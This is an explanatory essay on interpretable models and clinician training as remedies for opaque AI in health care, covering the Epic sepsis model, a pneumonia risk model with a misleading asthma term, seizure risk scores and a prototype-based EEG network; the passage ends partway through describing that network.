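# Interpretable models and clinician training as answers to opaque AI in health care

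## The transparency problem and the two remedies

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, find disease in medical images, and suggest treatments and doses. Many of these tools use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to the records of past patients instead of writing the decision rules by hand. The model then turns a new patient's data into a score, a label or a recommendation. Clinicians often see only this output, not how the model produced it or for which kinds of patients it tends to fail.

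An opaque AI tool, or black-box model, is one whose users cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. People often propose two remedies together. The first is to build interpretable models, in which a person can read the calculation that produces each output. The second is to teach doctors, nurses and students how AI tools work and how they fail. Both rest on the testable assumption that clinicians who understand more will make better decisions, including when the tool is wrong.

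### Where opacity comes from

In *Black Box Medicine and Transparency*, Ordish and Hall (2020) apply Burrell's (2016) typology of opacity to medicine. Opacity can come from complexity, when an observer who has the training algorithm and the data still cannot relate the model's inputs to its outputs. It can also come from secrecy, when a company withholds what people would need to read a model that may itself be readable. The third source is the reader's lack of training, since a ward doctor may be unable to follow a model that a statistician could follow with the same information.

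A remedy for one cause of opacity does little for the others. A simple model remains opaque if its owner keeps the weights secret, and training clinicians does not reveal them. Publishing the millions of weights in a large neural network would not help anyone at the bedside.

Simple models can also be misunderstood. Ordish and Hall borrow an example from Molnar, in which a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. The weight for rooms can be negative because floor area already provides much of the same information. A reader who looked only at that weight would conclude that rooms make a house cheaper. Some participants in the roundtables behind the work disliked the term "black box" because any model is in principle interpretable with enough expertise and information. That may be true for a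 research group that can spend a month studying a model, but a clinician has only a few minutes to interpret one.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning of sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

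The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a penalized logistic regression, a type of model about as readable as statistical models get. It converted a weighted sum of inputs from the record into a risk, with a penalty during fitting to keep the weights small. The model was opaque far more because Epic kept it proprietary than because it was complex. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the outside researchers who tested it raised its opacity as a concern.

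*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. External validation means checking a model on patients other than those its developers used. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given them timely antibiotics.

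Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the target the model learned. Epic had identified past cases by billing codes and had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

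The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, of 77,000 adults at the same health system, that measured how much this mattered. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. It did so 62% of the time with only the data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the health record encodes clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, and that the model was relying on it.

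Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it (a method called gradient boosting), and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data. Epic also said it had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and fell only slightly when the team used only scores from before clinicians first showed suspicion of sepsis. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

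The measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model without showing its scores to staff and obtained AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94 under three definitions of sepsis. They note that Epic makes full details of the development strategy available to its customers, so the model is now only partly secret. Epic reported that in August 2025 more than 100 organizations still used the old version, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

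This history complicates the case for readable models, because the second version is more accurate than the first but harder to read. The new definition and local tuning were introduced along with the new type of model, so nobody can tell whether complexity produced the gain. Reading the first version might still have helped. Wong and colleagues list its use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for its poor performance, and a reviewer who saw antibiotics among the inputs would have had reason to ask whether the model was merely following doctors' decisions.

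### What each remedy should do

Transparency could be useful before a hospital starts using a tool, when a clinician acts on its output, and when a patient asks for reasons. An interpretable model should help in all three cases. A reviewer can look for faults that can't be seen from an accuracy figure, such as that antibiotic input. Additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, make this inspection easier. A clinician who sees that a high score depends mainly on one laboratory value, and who knows that the sample was spoiled, can discard the score. A patient who asks about a score can learn what actually produced it.

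When nobody can read the model itself, developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. Examples include a heat map that colours the influential parts of an X-ray and a paragraph of reasoning from a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may do harm by reassuring the reviewer about a faulty model or the clinician about a wrong output, and by giving the patient an incorrect reason for the output.

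Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that developers should design interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, doubting that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. The central empirical question is whether an interpretable model can be as accurate as the best opaque one for a given medical task. The answer may well differ between tabulated laboratory values and scans.

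Training aims at AI literacy, which is knowledge of what AI tools can do, how they fail and how to check their output. A practical advantage is that it also helps with tools that a hospital has already bought but whose workings it cannot inspect. For example, a trained clinician could use the Michigan figures, in which sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays, 12% of stays with an alert and 5.4% of stays without one. The absence of an alert should therefore provide little reassurance, and a doctor can know this without seeing the model's weights. Before buying a tool, a hospital with the same knowledge would ask how the developer had defined sepsis and from what point it had measured time.

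Training should also counter automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The case for this benefit is less secure, and settling it requires trials with trained physicians. A clinician who knows that a tool errs in one case out of five still does not know which outputs are wrong. A trained clinician also cannot tell a patient why an opaque model gave a particular score, only how often such scores are right.

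### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Appropriate reliance means following a tool's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. To observe reliance directly, an experimenter has to record the clinician's judgement before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a user began with the correct answer, received wrong advice and switched. If the first judgement and the advice agree, the experimenter cannot infer reliance.

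A coarser measure needs only the final decisions:

accuracy with AI = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Here p is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Suppose a tool has p = 0.8, and clinicians use it on 100 cases, first with only its advice and then with an explanation added.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
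|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 72 correct (0.90) | 76 correct (0.95) |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 10 correct (0.50) | 6 correct (0.30) |
| All 100 cases | 82 correct (0.82) | 82 correct (0.82) |

With the explanation, clinicians correct fewer than a third of the cases that the tool gets wrong, down from half without it. A study that reported only the bottom row would still show no effect from the explanation. An average can hide a larger loss of this kind when the tool is more accurate. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, a gain of one percentage point on those cases cancels a loss of p/(1 − p) points on the cases it gets wrong, or four points at p = 0.8 and nineteen at p = 0.95.

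*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found something similar outside medicine. In its fact-checking experiments, some forms of AI assistance helped people most when the AI's verdict was correct and harmed them most when it was wrong, and overall accuracy was no higher than without that assistance. Showing people the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, helped when the verdict was correct and did no harm when it was wrong.

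Explanations do not always weaken protection against wrong advice in this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding them raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there was no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports a clearer benefit, with over-reliance falling more when the explanation made the AI's mistake more obvious. For medicine, this suggests asking whether a clinician can check an explanation against the patient with less effort than working through the case alone.

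The formula counts every error alike, although missing a case of sepsis is much worse than ordering a needless blood test. For uncommon conditions, p can also mislead. By the Michigan counts, the first Epic model classified about 80% of stays correctly, the same p as the invented tool, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly. The calculation for a warning system therefore has to treat patients with and without the disease separately. It also needs the accuracy of unaided clinicians on the same cases, because the cases an AI gets wrong may be hard for people too.

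### Trust, satisfaction, accuracy and patient outcomes

Studies of AI advice measure different outcomes. Satisfaction, meaning whether users liked a tool, an explanation or a course, is the weakest evidence about care. Trust, usually measured by questionnaire, is the next weakest. A higher trust score is not always better, since more trust in a bad tool is dangerous. Trust scores also don't reliably predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

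Decision accuracy ranks higher, provided that the study reports it separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Confidence is not a substitute for accuracy. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Medical studies often measure accuracy with clinical vignettes, which are written or simulated patient cases. Vignettes let researchers give clinicians wrong advice without endangering patients, but they leave out interruptions, colleagues and the chance to examine the patient again.

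The goal is better patient outcomes, such as fewer deaths and complications, but few studies measure them. The 2026 validation of Epic's second sepsis model did not set out to measure its effect on mortality. There is a mortality result for a different Epic product, the Deterioration Index. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that mortality among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%; the 18% in the title is the drop in the odds of death after adjustment for risk. Other changes in care over the same period may have contributed. The system automatically alerted rapid response teams once a patient reached the highest-risk threshold, so deaths could have fallen even if no one on the ward understood the score.

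## A pneumonia risk model whose parts can be read

The best-known case of people finding a fault in a medical model by reading it concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large project at several institutions compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. With such predictions, doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe what went wrong in that project and apply a newer kind of readable model to some of the same data.

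### The asthma rule

The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged them too risky to use on patients because of a rule produced by a less accurate method, whose if-then rules people could read. The rule assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

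The rule contradicts medical knowledge, but it described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had no input for that care, so it assigned the lower risk to asthma itself.

The low score correctly predicts what happens to asthmatic patients under usual care, but using it to decide admissions would be dangerous because that care is what made the score low. An asthmatic patient would be scored as low risk, go home and miss the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive. A test on held-out patients would not expose the fault, since those patients had received the same care, and the rule would, if anything, raise the measured accuracy.

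The project team reasoned that neural networks trained on the same patients must have learned the same pattern, although Caruana and colleagues report no test of this. The team knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from its inputs, but it worried more about faults that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network that had learned to score them as low risk would recommend sending them home. The team therefore used logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

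Developers and doctors found the asthma error while reviewing the models before a planned clinical trial, when they had time to go through a list of rules. The paper does not name whoever first noticed the rule, but it thanks two physicians, Michael Fine and Greg Cooper, for help with the data and the model, and both had co-written a 1995 report on the rule-based system. The discovery is good evidence that readable models help reviewers, but it leaves open whether a doctor on a busy ward would have spotted the same fault in a single patient's score. Nobody in this case measured whether clinicians made better decisions with the model than without it.

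In a later talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on the records of a million patients that reaches an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He argued that the model would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### How the model works

The 2015 model belongs to the family of generalized additive models (GAMs), which give each input its own curve and add up the heights of the curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes them as a broad class that contains linear models, which in turn contain the points scores that doctors can add up by hand. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which also allows terms for pairs of variables:

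log-odds of death = constant + sum of f(one variable) + sum of f(two variables)

If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Logistic regression is the special case in which there are no pairs and every f is a straight line. A curve for body temperature can show that both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous, which a straight line cannot do because it can only rise or only fall.

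The training program fits the curves by gradient boosting, which Epic's second sepsis model also uses, but here each small tree uses only one variable. A tree for age might split patients at 66 and give the older group a slightly higher score. The sum of all the age trees is the age curve, which can bend wherever the data support it.

Once the single-variable curves are finished, the program looks for pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia data have 46 variables and so 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers kept 10 pairs, a number they chose by cross-validation, which tests each choice on patients left out of the fitting. The finished model therefore has 56 terms, each shown as a graph or, for a pair, a coloured grid. The researchers fitted the model 100 times on resampled patients and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied.

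Reading the model means going through these graphs. The age graph is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. It has a small jump at 67, which the researchers thought might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. It also dips after 100, probably because the data include so few people that old. The heart-rate graph showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the dataset coded normal heart rates as zero.

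The asthma graph falsely showed asthma lowering risk, as the rule-based system had twenty years earlier. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the 1990s project had not recognised. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too. They proposed investigating both graphs and then probably removing or redrawing them.

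The model is easy to edit because its terms are separate. The researchers shift each curve so that it averages zero across the training patients, and put the overall death rate into the constant. A developer can then delete a curve without changing the average prediction.

### One patient's score

The following numbers are invented but typical in size for the model. The patient is 76, has asthma, breathes fast and has high blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

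| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant (average risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 76 | +0.10 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | +0.40 |
| Breathing rate | +0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| All other terms | −0.20 |
| Total | −1.80 |

To turn the total into a probability, the model computes 1 / (1 + exp(1.80)), which is 0.14, or 14%. If a developer deletes the asthma term, the total rises to −1.50 and the risk to 18%. If physicians instead redraw the term at +0.30, the total rises to −1.20 and the risk to 23%. A hospital that admits patients with a risk above 15% would send this patient home under the original model and admit them under either edited one.

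The physicians cannot determine from the data whether +0.30 is the right value, because few asthmatic patients in it went without intensive care. The edit replaces a misleading estimate with a medical judgement, and someone must be responsible for that judgement.

Caruana and colleagues applied the same method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained the model on 195,901 patients with 3,956 variables each, and it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can carefully review that many graphs, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each added to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms all counted hospital stays, which totaled 40, including 19 in the past year. A clinician can check such a list quickly, but a fault like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among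 thousands of lesser terms. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough.

### Accuracy compared with opaque models

Rudin rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, and criticises a well-known diagram of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it was not based on data. Caruana and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy on both of their problems. The opaque methods in their results are random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

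| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M scored highest on pneumonia and matched LogitBoost on readmission. The paper gives no exact figure for the neural networks on this pneumonia dataset, but it puts their AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression, which makes them roughly equal to the GA2M. Logistic regression was at a disadvantage because medical experts had divided age and other continuous measurements into ranges for it. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

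Both interpretable and opaque models have improved since 2015. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several newer additive models, including the explainable boosting machine, which learns its curves from boosted trees, and neural additive models, which use a small neural network for each curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats a claim from earlier work that the explainable boosting machine is about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program.

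The main new opaque models are tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables of data. One of them, TabPFN, takes the records of a new group of patients as context and makes predictions without further training. According to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), these models are most promising for learning complex interactions and for transferring knowledge to small datasets, which are common in medicine.

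So far, opaque models have usually scored only slightly better than simple ones, with exceptions. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports results for logistic regression, a simple model, and TabPFN, an opaque one, on nine clinical classification tasks. Their scores were within 0.02 of each other on eight tasks, with logistic regression slightly ahead on two of those. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, logistic regression scored 0.688 and TabPFN 0.818, which means the simple model would misrank 31% of patient pairs and the opaque one 18%. The gap can also differ between versions of the same dataset. In *RAD-TFM* (2026), logistic regression trailed TabPFN by 0.072 on one version of a dataset called SPECTF and by 0.007 on the other.

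Newer opaque methods do not always outperform older ones. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive care records, scoring 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. TabPFN-3 did better on small datasets for diabetes and heart disease.

Recent studies of single conditions are just as mixed. In *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients*, XGBoost scored 0.92 in external validation and logistic regression scored 0.862. *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* found only a modest advantage for XGBoost in validation. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, which concerns bleeding around the brain, the two methods scored 0.885 and 0.881. That study had only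 78 patients, and the researchers warn that it could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.03, so the near tie does not show that the methods are equally good.

Nearly all of these comparisons use logistic regression, the least flexible readable model in the 2015 table. Replacing its straight lines with curves gained 0.011 on pneumonia and 0.027 on readmission. A GA2M might have closed some of the newer gaps, but it is unknown whether it would have closed the gap on the kidney dataset.

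Developers sometimes choose an opaque model even when a readable one does about as well. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* found that LASSO, a linear model that drops unhelpful inputs, performed comparably to XGBoost. The researchers still chose XGBoost, citing its handling of missing values and outliers, its ability to model interactions, and the option of explaining its predictions afterwards with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

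### Should medicine insist on interpretable models?

Rudin would regard that choice as a mistake. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends a position that, together with hers, amounts to an argument with four premises.

Premise 1: For data with meaningful variables, an interpretable model can usually match a black box.

Rudin adds that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. The odd heart-rate graph in the pneumonia model gave its developers the same kind of opportunity.

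Grote (*The Allure of Simplicity*, 2023) is sympathetic but points out that this premise is empirical, so a new type of model could refute it for any given task. He doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace the best deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) on tasks where deep learning performs very well. He also notes that a decision tree with enough branches becomes unreadable. The recent figures support the premise for most tabulated clinical data, but the kidney result shows why developers have to check it each time.

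Premise 2: Adding an explanation to a black box is no substitute for a model that people can read.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be a complete readable model, so the hospital could discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. Grote replies that imperfect explanations can still expose glaring faults. He also finds the boundary between interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations blurred. Developers can build a display of influential image regions into the last layers of a network or attach one afterwards, and the built-in display is not obviously more faithful. This doubt applies to such hybrids but not to an additive model, which makes its prediction by adding up the same contributions it shows the user.

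Premise 3: Reading a model protects patients from faults that accuracy tests miss.

The asthma rule is the standard example, but the philosopher Alex John London rejects the general demand for interpretability that people base on such cases. According to Hatherley and colleagues, he argues that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine accepts such treatments because tests show that they work. According to Grote, London would hold AI tools to the same standard, preferably with randomised trials, and would not object to an opaque tool that passed.

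This is a strong objection to banning opaque tools outright. A randomised trial of admission decisions would measure deaths directly, so it could reveal a fault like the asthma rule that a test on old records would miss. However, the trial would reveal the fault through harm to its asthmatic patients, whereas the 1990s team found the rule before any patient was exposed to it.

Grote also replies that a drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, but a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital has different patients, cameras or ways of labelling data. He cites a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. A readable model gives a reviewer the chance to find faults, but Grote also cites research in which people had trouble noticing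 errors even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in.

Premise 4: A less accurate model that clinicians understand may do patients more good than a more accurate one that they do not.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a diagnosis or risk score helps nobody until a clinician acts on it, so an accurate black box is no use if doctors ignore it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, and do so more readily when they find the algorithm opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also describe a study in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas and did not need it to be very accurate.

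London responds that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of an offsetting benefit. Hatherley and colleagues apply the same phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy. They show that interpretability could have benefits, but cite no trial in which patients did better with the less accurate, readable tool. Clinicians who accept a readable model more readily could also over-rely on it more.

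Rudin concludes, in Hatherley and colleagues' summary, that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without showing that no interpretable model can match it. Hatherley and colleagues make a weaker claim. They accept that opaque tools could bring large benefits and object only to putting accuracy first in every case. Grote also prefers models whose behaviour is known and stable to ones that usually perform very well but can fail badly.

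For tabulated data, a weaker rule than Rudin's would have few drawbacks. Developers could fit an additive model first, have physicians review it, and report how much accuracy an opaque model adds. A gain of 0.005 would hardly justify losing the ability to find another rule like the asthma one, but a gain of 0.13 might well, because using the readable model would then mean misjudging many more patients.

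### Limits of reading a model

A curve shows how risk differs between patients in the data, but not what would happen if a doctor intervened. In the readmission model, one patient's high risk came largely from the doses of six drugs, several of them for chemotherapy. Stopping the drugs would not keep the patient out of hospital, since the high doses probably meant that the cancer was not responding to treatment. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret the models causally because they are easy to read.

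Correlated variables cause another difficulty, because a model can divide their combined effect between them in different ways. Blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, for example, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. If the two together should add 0.4 to the log-odds, the model could assign 0.4 to one and nothing to the other, 0.2 to each, or 0.6 to urea nitrogen and −0.2 to creatinine. The predictions would be almost the same for patients in whom both are raised, but a reader who saw only the −0.2 would think that high creatinine was protective. The negative weight for rooms in the house-price example arises in the same way.

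This also affects repairs. If developers remove asthma from the data and retrain the model, it can attribute part of asthma's false protective effect to related variables such as wheezing. Deleting the asthma curve from the trained model avoids that transfer, but leaves any false protective effect already attributed to wheezing. Anyone who edits one curve therefore also needs to check the curves for related variables.

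Additive models also need inputs that mean something to a person. The pneumonia model used chest X-rays only as yes-or-no findings, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe. A doctor could learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in a raw X-ray, because the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on lung tissue in the next.

Grote notes that the breakthrough studies in which AI matched specialists at reading medical images all used deep learning. Rudin maintains that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Grote considers hybrid designs the most promising for images, such as networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples. A person can follow the final comparison in these networks but not the many layers of calculation that lead to it.

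## Interpretable models for reading brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units need it because unconscious patients can have seizures without visible movement. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports seizures in about 20% of severely ill patients who have an EEG because of an altered mental state. Nearly 40% of monitored patients have less distinct patterns, which may also cause harm if they persist.

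Rudin and the neurologists she works with have built two kinds of interpretable model for brain recordings. One is a score that a doctor can add up by hand. The other is a neural network that compares each new recording with stored examples. Grote considers this kind of hybrid design promising.

### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

A common way to make a points score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, which can do damage. If three warning signs each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, and the score ignores a patient who has every one of them. RiskSLIM (Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Model), the subject of Ustun and Rudin's *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), avoids rounding by considering only whole-number scores in the first place. It looks for the points that minimise

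average logistic loss + C × number of items with non-zero points

The logistic loss is large when a score gives a low risk to patients who later had seizures, or a high risk to patients who did not. C is a penalty for each item, so an item stays in the score only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty. Developers can add constraints, such as a maximum number of items. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) explains that the method chooses the items and their points together and needs no adjustment afterwards.

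The search is hard because 20 candidate items with 11 permitted values each give more than 10^20 possible scores. RiskSLIM uses a cutting-plane algorithm, which approximates the curved surface of the loss with flat planes that touch it from below. The program finds the best whole-number score on this simpler surface, calculates the true loss there, adds a new plane at that point and repeats. Because the planes never rise above the true surface, they give a lower limit on the loss that any permitted score could achieve. When the loss of the best score found so far equals that limit, no better score exists.

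In 2017 Struck and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build a score for seizure risk in intensive care. Its name, 2HELPS2B, is a mnemonic for its six items. The last column of the table gives the scores for an invented patient who had a seizure before admission and whose EEG shows left-sided sharp waves that repeat about once a second.

| Letters | Finding | Points | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2H | A rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 | 0 |
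| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges (sharp waves typical of epilepsy) | 1 | 0 |
| L | Periodic or rhythmic patterns on one side, or independent periodic patterns on both | 1 | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, such as fast or sharp activity on top of the main pattern | 1 | 0 |
| S | A history of seizures | 1 | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may be short seizures | 2 | 0 |
| | Total | | 2 |

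The total gives the risk of a seizure during monitoring:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − total))

A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This patient's 2 points give a risk of 27%. If the sharp waves speed up to 2.5 per second, the total becomes 3 and the risk 50%. If the family then explains that the earlier "seizure" was a fainting fit, a doctor can subtract one point without a computer. Making the same correction to a black-box score would require running the software again with the new input.

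*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applies the 2HELPS2B score to routine EEGs, because many hospitals underuse the continuous monitoring it was designed for. According to the paper, earlier studies had validated the score for seizures without convulsions in critically ill patients and patients with acute brain injury. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a retrospective study at several centres, relates the score to whether patients wake up and whether they die in hospital.

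The score would mainly be used to decide how long to monitor each patient. Long monitoring is laborious and costly, especially at night, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* notes that where equipment is scarce, a long recording for one patient can prevent another from being monitored. A low score could justify stopping early, and some indirect evidence suggests that this would do little harm. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomised 364 patients to 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures and related patterns, but mortality at six months was similar. The trial didn't test ways of choosing who needs longer monitoring, so it doesn't show what hospitals gain by using 2HELPS2B. A direct test would compare monitoring hours, missed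 seizures and patient outcomes on wards with and without the score.

The score also depends on someone reading the EEG correctly. Five of its six items are patterns that a trained person must recognise, and trained people often disagree. In a study by Barnett and colleagues, 124 raters from 18 centres labelled recordings, and pairs of raters agreed only 52% of the time on average. Anyone can check the addition in 2HELPS2B, but a nurse on a night shift may not be able to tell whether the L item should be scored.

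### A network that compares recordings with examples

Barnett and colleagues built their network, ProtoPMed-EEG, to help with that earlier step. It sorts recordings into six classes. One is seizures. Four cover periodic discharges (sharp waves that repeat at regular intervals) and rhythmic delta activity (slow, regular waves), each split into lateralized (mainly on one side) and generalized (across both sides). The sixth covers everything else, including normal recordings. The data came from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the researchers treated the label that most raters chose as correct.

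The network stores 45 prototypes, each corresponding to a real patient's recording. Each class has five prototypes, and each of the 15 possible pairs of classes has one, because many recordings fall between two classes. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the prototypes and then replaces each one with the most similar real recording that at least 20 experts have labelled. Without this replacement, a prototype would be a list of numbers rather than a recording that a doctor could examine.

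The 2022 preprint of the work, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, sets out how the network classifies a new recording:

1. It cuts the 50-second recording into five pieces. A neural network turns each piece into 255 numbers, which makes 1,275 numbers for the whole recording.
2. It treats these numbers as a direction in space and measures the angle between that direction and each prototype's. The cosine of the angle is the similarity: 1 for an identical direction and 0 for a right angle.
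3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, called the affinity, that links the prototype to a class, and adds up the products for each class.
4. It converts the six totals into probabilities that sum to 100%.

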